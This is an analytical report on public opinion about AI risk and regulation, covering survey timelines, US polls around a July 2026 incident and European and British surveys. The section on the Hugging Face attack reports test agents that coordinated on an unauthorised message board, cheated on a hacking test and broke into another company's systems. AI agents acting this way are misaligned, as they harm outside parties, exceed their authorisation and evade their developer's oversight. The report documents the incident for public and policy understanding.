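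The survey asked attendees to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their estimates describe the risk without effective regulation. The event is modest evidence that an hour of discussion can raise perceived risk among interested newcomers. It doesn't isolate the effect of a nearer date, and the survey didn't ask when attendees expected a catastrophe or which laws they wanted.

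### When people expect very capable AI

The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is an early source on when Americans themselves expect advanced AI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,099 US adults guessed, between May and July 2023, how many years away several milestones were. Excluding people who answered "never", the median guess was two years for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or by 2025, and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence, or by 2028.

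The Sentience Institute, which runs the survey, notes that it did not define the terms for respondents. Experts usually treat AGI as roughly human-level AI, yet respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI, which suggests that many were guessing at what the terms meant. The institute also asked when a capability would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. In the same survey, 48% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but they gave no date.

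More recent surveys also cover the timing of AI capabilities more often than the timing of dangers. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, forecasters with strong records and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. As an exception, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked Swedes about the likelihood and timing of uncontrollable superintelligent AI.

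The form of the question can change when people appear to expect sentient AI by decades. In the AIMS survey, the median estimate was that sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences, would arrive in five years. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems (2025)*, members of the public gave probabilities for particular years, and the median probability of AI having subjective experience by 2050 was 50%. The wording of the two surveys also differs in other ways, but it would be unwise to treat either figure as a firm belief that drives people's politics.

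### Do people who expect it sooner want more regulation?

In the 2023 AIMS survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development. The Sentience Institute argued that policymakers should expect more support for AI legislation if people think advanced AI is five years away. That is plausible, but the institute inferred it from two separate results, that people expected advanced AI soon and that support for regulation was high, without showing that the same people held both views. The 71% is also somewhat inflated. When the question was about opposing such regulation, 37% said they opposed it, so the two figures add up to 108%.

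Even a clear correlation wouldn't show that expecting AI sooner makes people want rules. Suppose half the population is generally anxious about technology and half is calm. Among the anxious, 60% expect dangerous AI soon and 80% want strict rules. Among the calm, 20% expect it soon and 50% want strict rules. Even if when people expect dangerous AI doesn't influence their policy views, strict rules would have 72.5% support among those who expect it soon and 60% among everyone else, because the first group contains a larger share of anxious people.

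The causation could also run the other way, if people who already want regulation find urgent forecasts more convincing. AI enthusiasts could hide a real effect, because they often expect rapid progress and dislike restrictions. Enough of them in a sample could offset the support from worried people who expect the same dates.

Karger and colleagues give some reason to doubt that people's forecasts explain much about which policies they support. The public's median forecasts for economic growth and employment differed only modestly from the economists', but 57.1% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists. The public was also more supportive of a universal basic income. Differences in values, or in beliefs about whether such programmes work, probably explain more of these gaps than different expectations about AI.

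The study also measured how much economists' disagreement about the future came from disagreement about the pace of AI. Respondents gave probabilities for different speeds of progress by 2030 and forecast the economy under each. For an outcome *Y*, such as economic growth, and a scenario *S*, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid S)]+\operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{E}[Y\mid S])$$

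If everyone knew how fast AI would progress, 94.9% of the variance in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 would remain. The rest comes from not knowing the pace. Karger and colleagues also separated each economist's own uncertainty from disagreement between economists. Disagreement about AI's effects at a given pace accounted for 16.1% of the total variance, and disagreement about the pace itself for 0.3%.

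This is evidence about economists and growth, and voters may think differently about catastrophe. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to predict each policy's effects if AI advanced rapidly, but didn't specify a pace when asking whether they supported the policies. So the study can't show whether people who favour modest measures now would accept stronger ones if they became convinced that progress was fast.

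### A direct test of timing

An experiment on the timing of catastrophe would keep the catastrophe the same and change only its date. Three groups might read that a panel of experts sees a 10% chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that kills millions. The first would read that nearly all of the risk falls in the next two years, the second that it falls around ten years from now, and the third around thirty. A control group would read no forecast. The three texts would have to give the same total risk, because a group that read only of "a 10% chance by 2028" might assume that more risk followed, and so react to a larger danger as well as a nearer one.

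The researchers would next ask when participants themselves expected such a catastrophe, to find out whether the text had changed their minds. They would offer a forced choice between compulsory and voluntary testing, and another that included a pause, with the costs stated. Participants would also rank AI against issues such as health care, to show whether a nearer date makes AI more important to them even if their opinions on the rules stay the same. The researchers could also ask whether a law could still help in time, because a two-year deadline could make people give up on regulation.

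Such a study would need a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in support between two groups, starting from about 50%, each group needs

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.25}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}570$$

people. Four groups would require nearly 6,300, more than two and a half times as many as Menon and Zhang surveyed.

Disbelief would shrink the measured effect. If the near date convinced only one reader in five, and support rose by ten points among those readers, support in the whole group would rise by two points. Researchers can recover the ten-point figure by dividing the change in support by the share of people whose expectations changed, provided the text affects support only by changing the date people expect. A vivid text might frighten readers who don't believe the date, which is another reason to keep everything except the date identical.

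No published experiment seems to have tested the timing of an AI catastrophe in this way by late 2026. *Governing Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a study of preferences about regulation, began by asking respondents how risky and unpredictable they thought AI was, but not when they expected harm. A registered trial called *Anticipating AI*, scheduled to run until 30 September 2026, concerns beliefs about technological progress and people's decisions about learning. Real events, such as the attack by AI agents in July 2026, may make danger feel closer than any survey text can, but they reach everyone at about the same time, so researchers have no randomly chosen control group.

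## American opinion before and after the July 2026 attack by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The attack was the kind of warning that might persuade the public to demand stricter rules. The best evidence on whether it did comes from polls that used the same question before and after the attack. These polls show little sign that it changed Americans' views on regulation, but they do show that AI became a much more important issue to voters in the months that followed.

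### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to examine what its agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

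The agents were taking a test of hacking ability in which OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and those agents began looking for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined in because they thought it would help the other agents.

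The three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and took no payment. OpenAI limited them mostly to the events of 7 to 13 July. It could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they flagged every removal that was important to their conclusions. They didn't check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

The news came out in stages. OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to a test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The company disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August, and both reports appeared on 26 August. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) noted that earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents were involved. OpenAI had not known that its agents were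 attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

The attack was a security breach, far below the scale of catastrophic harm. But many AI agents worked together against their developer's restrictions without the developer noticing, a scenario that people who fear losing control of AI have warned about.

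### Opinion before the attack

Americans favoured regulation by a wide margin before the attack. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a 2025 survey that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project. In it, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind. The survey also found that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% held both views.

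Between 17 February and 20 March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 65% said too little and 8% too much. Even among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43% said too little.

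Americans were also growing more pessimistic about AI before the attack. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 44% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. By March 2026, 55% did, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). Over the same period, the share expecting more good than harm fell by four points and the share with no opinion fell by seven, so more of the new pessimists may have come from the undecided than from the optimists.

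In May, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation. Forty percent said extremely urgent and 37% said very urgent. Asked which should come first in regulation, 80% chose protecting the public and 19% chose promoting innovation. Support for caution was already so high on some questions that even a frightening event could not have raised it much. It was lower on the Annenberg and Quinnipiac questions, so it could have risen further there.

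### September and October polls

In the autumn, several pollsters asked about the speed of AI development. Hendrix (2026) collected the exact wording of their questions in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. Two of the polls, conducted within about a week of each other in September, got very different results.

| What US AI companies should do | CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Quinnipiac, 24–27 September |
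|---|---|---|
| Stop | 12% | 30% |
| Slow down | 43% | 47% |
| Keep the current pace | 37% | 14% |
| Speed up | 7% | 5% |

Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems" and described both stopping and slowing down as lasting "until their safety can be evaluated", while CBS set no such condition. Far more people seem willing to accept a pause than an open-ended stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that the public wants to slow development but not stop it. That is accurate for the CBS question but fits Quinnipiac's result less well, since nearly a third of Quinnipiac's respondents chose a temporary stop.

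The combined share for stopping or slowing down was 55% in one poll and 77% in the other. That 22-point gap is much too large to be a change of opinion within a week. It is also larger than any change in views on regulation that pollsters measured during 2026, so comparing a spring poll with a differently worded autumn poll would reveal very little about the attack's effect on opinion.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked a similar question in late September, and 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Nearly as many wanted the government to protect workers.

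Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. When asked to choose, 52% were still more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents doing it, even though hundreds of agents had attacked a company on their own initiative two months earlier.

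### Questions repeated in the same words

Navigator Research, a polling project with an advisory committee drawn largely from progressive groups, found 66% in favour of more AI regulation in October 2026. Its earlier figure was 60%, from a survey that Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025), in *Views of AI and data centers*, describe as covering 1,000 registered voters between 4 and 8 December 2025. Navigator's surveys each have approximately 1,000 interviews, according to Navigator Research's *Navigator Update 05.07.2026* (2026). If the October survey did too, the margin of error for the difference between the two results is

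$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times 0.40}{1000}+\frac{0.66\times 0.34}{1000}}\approx 0.042$$

or 4.2 percentage points. Six points exceeds that, but the formula ignores weighting. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.67, which means that its 1,320 weighted interviews were about as precise as 790 from a simple random sample. If weighting reduced Navigator's precision as much, the margin rises to 5.5 points. The increase still passes, though only just, and rounding could hide a true difference nearer five points. Navigator also recruits from an online panel that people choose to join, so the calculation is only a guide. A modest real increase is the most likely explanation.

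The table compares it with other repeated questions. Annenberg calculated its own margin of error, and the other margins assume the same loss of precision from weighting. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,397 adults in March, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*, and 1,202 in September.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result | Change in points | Margin for the change |
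|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65% (February–March) | 68% (June–July) | +2.5 | ±4.7 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 55% (March) | 53% (September) | −2 | ±5.0 |
| There should be more AI regulation (Navigator Research) | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October) | +6 | ±5.5 |
| AI is among the top five issues for the president and Congress (Navigator Research) | 7% (December 2025) | 21% (October) | +14 | ±3.9 |

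Quinnipiac's two polls are the cleanest comparison of opinion before and after the attack. They make it unlikely that the share of people expecting harm rose by more than about three points. But Quinnipiac asked about people's own daily lives, and someone could find the attack alarming without expecting it to affect their own life. The question also wasn't about rules for AI.

Annenberg's second survey ended on 19 July, just before OpenAI made the break-in public, so it shows the earlier trend in opinion. The increase of 2.5 points in four months could easily be chance. If it was real, opinion was moving by about 0.6 points a month, the same rate as Navigator's increase of six points in ten months. A slow drift that began well before the attack would then explain Navigator's whole increase.

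Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people both times, which also helps test whether respondents invent their opinions on the spot. The correlation between their two answers about AI's expected effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 means perfect agreement and random guessing would give roughly zero. Most people evidently have some lasting attitude towards AI, though the centre didn't publish the correlation for the regulation question.

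### What else could have moved opinion

Even a clear increase in support for regulation would have several possible causes, including worry about jobs. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that in April 2026, 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation in the United States and 21% thought it helped. A person who fears unemployment may want "more regulation" without thinking about rogue agents.

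Opposition to building a data centre locally rose from 49% to 61% between two surveys conducted before the attack was known, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). The same respondents' views on regulation barely changed, so opposition to a local data centre doesn't necessarily lead to support for AI rules. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI also came out before the second survey, so it probably had no large immediate effect on national opinion, though it could still have influenced Catholics or had a slower effect.

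The September appeal by AI company leaders to slow development is harder to rule out as an influence on opinion, because the autumn polls on speed and regulation all came after it. By then, agents from Anthropic and Meta had also intruded on outside systems. A respondent in October could have been reacting to any of these events, or to President Trump's rejection of a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins".

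Party politics may explain much of Navigator's six-point increase. Support for more regulation rose by 11 points among Democrats, from 63% to 74%, but by only four among independents and two among Republicans. If Democrats made up two-fifths of each sample, they contributed more than four of the six points. According to Hendrix, The Washington Post reported in September that Democrats were using the midterm campaign to attack Trump's resistance to AI rules. Democratic voters may have been following their party as much as reacting to the July attack.

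Polls for *The Economist* show a similar pattern. In late May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In early October the figures were 82% and 59%, so the gap between the parties had grown from 5 to 23 percentage points. The October poll covered registered voters and the May figures appear to cover all adults, which could account for some of the change. If most of the change is real, a stable national average could hide a rise among Democrats and a fall among Republicans.

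The attack may still have alarmed Republicans while Trump's opposition to a slowdown reassured them, in which case polls would show only the net change. The questions that pollsters repeated also didn't separate people who had heard of the attack from people who hadn't. A survey that asked about it could have compared the two groups, but people who follow AI news differ from others in many ways, so the attack might not explain a difference in their opinions.

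Fear of falling behind other countries also limits how much a warning can increase support for regulation. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll from September in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether slowing down was acceptable if the country might fall behind. Many people who already believe in the danger still hesitate to slow down, so a more vivid warning may not persuade them.

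### How much AI mattered to voters

AI was a minor issue for voters in the spring of 2026. Puck's *May 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters to pick the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16. Only 4% picked AI for either, while 52% picked the cost of living. That same month, 77% told Fox News that federal action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent. Evidently most people who call AI regulation urgent when asked about it care more about other issues.

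Open questions gave AI even less weight. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay written in May, points to a Fox News poll from the previous month in which voters named their most important issue in their own words. At most 1% could have named AI. The essay argues that Americans were anxious about AI but had not yet begun a political backlash, which it thinks would require concrete demands for punitive policies. It expects that to come only if unemployment rises by about two percentage points and people blame AI. (The author admits that the two-point figure is arbitrary.)

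Navigator Research asked registered voters to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. The 10-point rise from August to October is about three times the difference that chance would normally produce between two samples of 1,000.

The timing suggests that the attack alone may not explain the change. The August result, which came after the first news of the attack, was only four points higher than the figure from eight months earlier. Most of the growth came after the detailed reports of 26 August, during the public argument over slowing down. Perhaps the attack mattered mainly because it gave company leaders and politicians something to argue about. That would also explain why AI's importance tripled while support for regulation rose only modestly,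 since a political argument can make people care more about an issue without changing sides.

In the October result, about a month before the midterm elections, AI was level with crime and taxes. Far more people chose inflation and living costs (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). Each respondent had five choices, so many of the 21% who chose AI probably had a different first choice. The Associated Press reported that data centres featured in several major races. But in Navigator's December survey people's main concern about data centres was higher utility bills, so a candidate who won votes by opposing them didn't necessarily win a mandate to prevent catastrophic harm.

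A candidate can lose votes by taking the majority's side if few people in that majority care much about the issue. Among 1,000 voters who divide as in Navigator's October survey, 660 would want more regulation and 120 would want less. If 3% of the first group and 20% of the second changed their vote over the issue, a candidate who backed regulation would gain about 20 votes and lose 24. The 3% and 20% are invented, but people who work in the industry may well care that much more than everyone else.

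A bill sometimes benefits when voters pay little attention to the issue. Legislators can pass a modest safety law if nobody powerful fights it, and they have little reason to fear that voters will punish them. But AI companies and their investors would certainly fight a costly measure such as a pause, so its supporters would need voters who care enough to push back.

Voters also need to know which party to reward. In December 2025, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI and 25% Republicans, according to Russell and colleagues, while most trusted neither or didn't know. The following autumn, the Associated Press and NORC still found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI, even though 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. When Navigator asked respondents to pick the three bodies they trusted most to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts, 33% a new federal agency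 and 21% AI companies, while 17% trusted none of the options.

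## Opinion in Europe and other Western democracies

Europeans support AI regulation about as widely as Americans do, even though the European Union (EU) already has a binding AI law, the AI Act, which became law in 2024. The Act bans some uses of AI, puts strict duties on others that it classes as high-risk, and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Britain has no comparable law, so polls from the EU and Britain help show whether people who say they want regulation are asking for new rules or are content with the ones they have.

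### Safety or innovation in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, reports a survey on which kinds of regulation people prefer. The survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults in December 2025, including at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents came from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education.

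Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals and picked one from each pair. A proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. In this method, called a conjoint experiment, a computer combines the features at random, so the effect of a feature is the difference between how often people choose proposals that have it and proposals that have the alternative.

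The table gives these effects in percentage points. An asterisk marks an effect that is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Government instead of technology firms | International instead of national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 |
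| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 |

Safety mattered about four times as much as either of the other features. The figures understate the preference for it, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, and there the aim couldn't decide the choice. In the remaining 57%, the share of people who picked the safety proposal was roughly

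$$0.5+\frac{0.125}{2\times 0.57}\approx 0.61$$

across all seven countries. The same calculation gives nearly 70% in Britain, 68% in Germany and 65% in the United States. These are solid majorities, but they are well short of the 80 to 90% that agree/disagree questions often produce. When innovation is the alternative, about a third of choices in these three countries go to innovation.

"Safety" in this experiment was also broader than protection against catastrophe. The pairs came in three sets, on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each set began with a short text on the benefits and risks, which included job losses, biased policing and weapons that operate with little human oversight. Safety mattered slightly more for warfare (13.7 points) than for the workplace (12.1) or policing (11.8). None of the proposals would have let a government block a dangerous model. All of them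 were some form of regulation, so the experiment didn't measure how many people would have preferred no regulation.

Before seeing any proposals, respondents rated whether AI was an opportunity or a risk to society, and how predictable its consequences were. People who leaned towards "risk" preferred safety over innovation more strongly, as did people who found AI unpredictable. But the two perceptions were only loosely related to whether people wanted regulation at all. The correlation between perceived risk and agreeing that AI requires regulation was just 0.11. For unpredictability it was −0.07, so people who found AI least predictable were, if anything, slightly less likely to want it regulated. Worry about AI seems to go with wanting a particular kind of rule more than with wanting rules in the first place. (Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the proposals but not the worries, so this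 part of the study is only correlational.)

Safety had a smaller effect on the choices of well-educated, well-paid managers and professionals, by 8.5 points, than on those of people with none of these three characteristics. However, the managers and professionals had a stronger preference for government rules over company rules. If legislators and senior officials resemble this group, that may help explain why these policymakers are less cautious than the public.

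About 39% of respondents failed a difficult attention check, which told them to ignore a question about their news habits and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". Preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed, so inattention probably hid some of the effect. In Britain only 3% of respondents were in the lowest education group, and the most heavily weighted person counted as 16 people. With weights this uneven, the 2,029 British interviews were about as precise as 440 equally weighted ones, compared with about 1,960 for Germany's 2,010. The difference between the British and German results on safety could therefore easily be due to chance.

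### Fear of losing control and the strictness of rules

A German survey shows a similar pattern with a fear that is closer to catastrophe. The polling firm FORSA telephoned 1,506 people aged 14 and over between 26 and 28 June 2023, on behalf of the federal government's press office. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, reanalysed the answers with a Bayesian network, a statistical model that connects each answer to the few others that directly help to predict it. The model gives the probability of any complete set of answers as

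$$P(X_1,\ldots,X_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P\left(X_i\mid \text{Parents}(X_i)\right)$$

where the "parents" of an answer are the ones that feed directly into it. Researchers can fix one answer and calculate how the others would change. This shows which opinions go together, but it doesn't prove that one causes another.

Overall, 90% of respondents said there should be legal requirements for AI. Support was 93.4% among people who thought the EU's rules were not strict enough, 92.2% among those who thought them appropriate, and 72.9% even among those who thought them too strict. Only 23% had heard of the AI Act, which was still a proposal at the time, so most respondents were judging rules they had just learned about.

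Cremaschi and colleagues report that opinions of the EU rules explain 32.9% of the variance in support for legal requirements. That figure seems to describe variation in the model's predicted probabilities. The sizes of the four groups (including people who didn't know) and their levels of support imply that these opinions account for only about 4.5% of the variation in people's actual answers. Support differs by 20 points between the two extremes, but few people thought the rules too strict, and nearly everyone wanted a law.

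About 70% of respondents in Germany agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, including 40% who agreed strongly. Among those who agreed strongly, 48% thought the EU's rules were not strict enough, compared with 14% of those who somewhat disagreed. Combining these figures with the ones above suggests that support for legal requirements differed much less, at about 91% of the most fearful group and 88% of the least fearful.

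### Keeping a law or making one

The newest EU-wide figure comes from Eurobarometer, the EU's official opinion survey. In the first half of 2026, 80% of Europeans wanted careful regulation of AI development, according to the European Commission's *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) reports that they backed the statement that AI development "should be carefully regulated to ensure safety", even if this meant some limits on developers. Only 15% wanted as few restrictions as possible, "even if this means some safety risks".

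Both statements mention a downside, but regulation would inconvenience developers, whereas a lack of it would endanger everyone, including the person answering. Support for regulation would probably be lower if the wording mentioned that it might delay new medicines or leave Europe further behind the United States.

The two answers add up to 95%, so few people seem to have been undecided. But in a nine-country survey discussed in Social Europe's commentary *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, 41 to 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or unsure about AI's merits. Evidently, many Europeans with no firm view of AI still choose regulation when a poll offers it as an option.

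The Eurobarometer question also can't separate people who are satisfied with the AI Act from people who want stricter rules, because both would choose careful regulation. The German survey is better evidence on this, although it is older. In 2023, 49% of Germans thought the planned rules were appropriate, 32% thought they were not strict enough and 11% thought they were too strict. If those views have lasted, about half of Germans want to keep the Act as it is and about a third want to go beyond it.

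This matters because the EU has begun to loosen the Act. In June 2026, the day before the Eurobarometer results came out, the European Parliament approved a postponement of some duties for high-risk systems. The EU said the delay would prevent legal uncertainty, while campaigners said the changes would favour big American technology companies. Someone who wants careful regulation could support or oppose the delay, so the 80% figure doesn't show what people think of it. The figure also can't show whether opinion is hardening, because Eurobarometer asked a different question in 2025. That survey asked whether public authorities should shape AI and other digital technologies so that they respect people's rights and values, and 83% thought this important, according to the Lisbon Council's *Public Authorities Priorities Related to Digital Technologies*.

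In Britain, people who support AI regulation mostly support rules that don't exist yet. The best British survey is by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% of 3,513 UK residents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in a survey before ChatGPT's release. In the same survey, 88% wanted the government or regulators to have the power to stop a harmful AI product. According to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, the survey was conducted in November 2024 on a probability-based panel, which recruits people at random and is therefore more trustworthy than a panel of volunteers.

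In late 2025 the institute commissioned another poll, in which 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. Hersey (2025), in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*, noted that the results came out a day after the technology minister had effectively ruled out a general AI bill for the foreseeable future. The institute, which isn't neutral on the subject, used the figures to argue for legislation in Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, which claims that the public "have never wanted regulation more".

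Other British polls show similar support for giving a public body real power. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), based on a survey of 2,911 adults and five focus groups, reports that 78% wanted the AI Security Institute, or a similar body, to have "real powers to make AI systems safe". The institute is a government body that tests advanced models but can't block their release. In a YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 74% supported turning the institute into a regulator, 71% favoured a licensing regime and 73% favoured halting the quick development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans (ControlAI, *2025 Poll Results*, 2025). ControlAI campaigns for these measures, so the figures on licensing and superintelligence deserve more caution until someone without a stake asks the same questions.

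On AI legislation, Canada and Australia are closer to Britain than to the EU. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Talbot Mills Research surveyed 2,010 Australian adults between 20 and 28 January 2026 for the philanthropic foundation Minderoo. Only 9% had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan, according to Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026). People can want AI to be safe without knowing what their government already does, but they can hardly judge whether safety requires a new law.

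In the seven-country study, Germans agreed only slightly less than Britons and Americans that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.30 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.54 in Britain and 5.40 in the United States. If having a law satisfied the demand for regulation, Germans should be noticeably less keen on it than Britons. Some Germans may have thought that AI was already regulated, but a gap that small could equally reflect how people in different countries use rating scales.

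### Distant dates and present worries

Europeans can want strict rules on AI without expecting a catastrophe soon. The closest evidence on the timing they expect comes from a Swedish survey, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025). It invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take part between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did. Respondents said whether AI would lead to various outcomes, and those who said it would then chose the period in which they expected it to happen.

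| Outcome | Within 10 years | 11–20 years | More than 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 59.1% |
| Very large deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 61.3% |
| AI performing all jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 71.6% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 9.5% | 13.7% | 10.8% | 66.1% |

About a third of Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence. Of those who did, half expected it within 15 years, though the most common answer was "more than 20 years". Swedes were about three times as likely to expect mass unemployment or serious damage to democracy within ten years as to expect uncontrollable superintelligence in that time.

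Some of these answers were probably guesses. More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI to match humans at every job, which is hard to reconcile unless they were thinking of jobs that require a body. The questions offered no "don't know" option, so the 66% who chose "never" must include some who weren't sure. Three-quarters of the people invited didn't respond. Older respondents tended to expect superintelligence sooner, and those who rated their own knowledge of AI highly tended to expect it later, but both relationships were weak.

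Fors Connolly and colleagues didn't ask about regulation. But if Swedes are as likely as other Europeans to want careful regulation, at least 46% of them (80 plus 66, minus 100) want it while believing that machines will never escape human control, and at least 70% want it without expecting machines to escape within ten years. The two surveys are nearly two years apart, and AI has advanced so much since 2024 that Swedes may now expect superintelligence sooner. Even so, the overlap is large enough that most support for regulation can't rest on a belief in imminent catastrophe.

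Problems more immediate than catastrophic harm probably explain much of this support. In the 2026 Eurobarometer, 87% agreed that online manipulation, including disinformation and deepfakes, threatens democracy. Europeans' main reservations about using AI themselves were privacy and inaccurate information. In Britain, the government's technology department, DSIT, found in a survey covering November 2025 to March 2026 that 74% were concerned about inaccurate information from AI. A law aimed at these problems wouldn't necessarily address a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, so politicians shouldn't assume the 80% support regulating both.

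### Why AI had not divided voters

Worries about jobs are also widespread, but European parties had given them little attention when Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024, and registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Some respondents read a statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician, who promised new jobs and higher productivity in one version, warned of job losses and worse working conditions in another, and gave both sides in a third. A control group read no statement.

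In the control group, 64% said politicians should intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

The three statements, one optimistic, one pessimistic and one balanced, didn't make people more willing to act. Respondents could support one of three real Change.org petitions that matched the statements, and 45% of the control group said they would sign one. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced this share by about three percentage points, and the pessimistic one had no significant effect. Only about 3% of the whole sample actually signed, and just over half of them chose the balanced petition.

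The statements also tended to weaken people's existing views. Optimistic statements reduced the demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, and warnings about jobs mostly affected people who had been optimistic. This would discourage a party that hopes to win votes by dividing people over AI. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have good reason to hesitate, even though many voters want them to act. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their policy views.

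The experiment is weaker evidence of how people respond once real parties take sides, because the fictitious politician had no party and respondents couldn't simply follow their own side. In the United States, the gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether AI is advancing too quickly grew sharply during 2026, which suggests that party loyalty matters. The statements were also about employment, and a politician who warned of mass deaths might provoke a different reaction.

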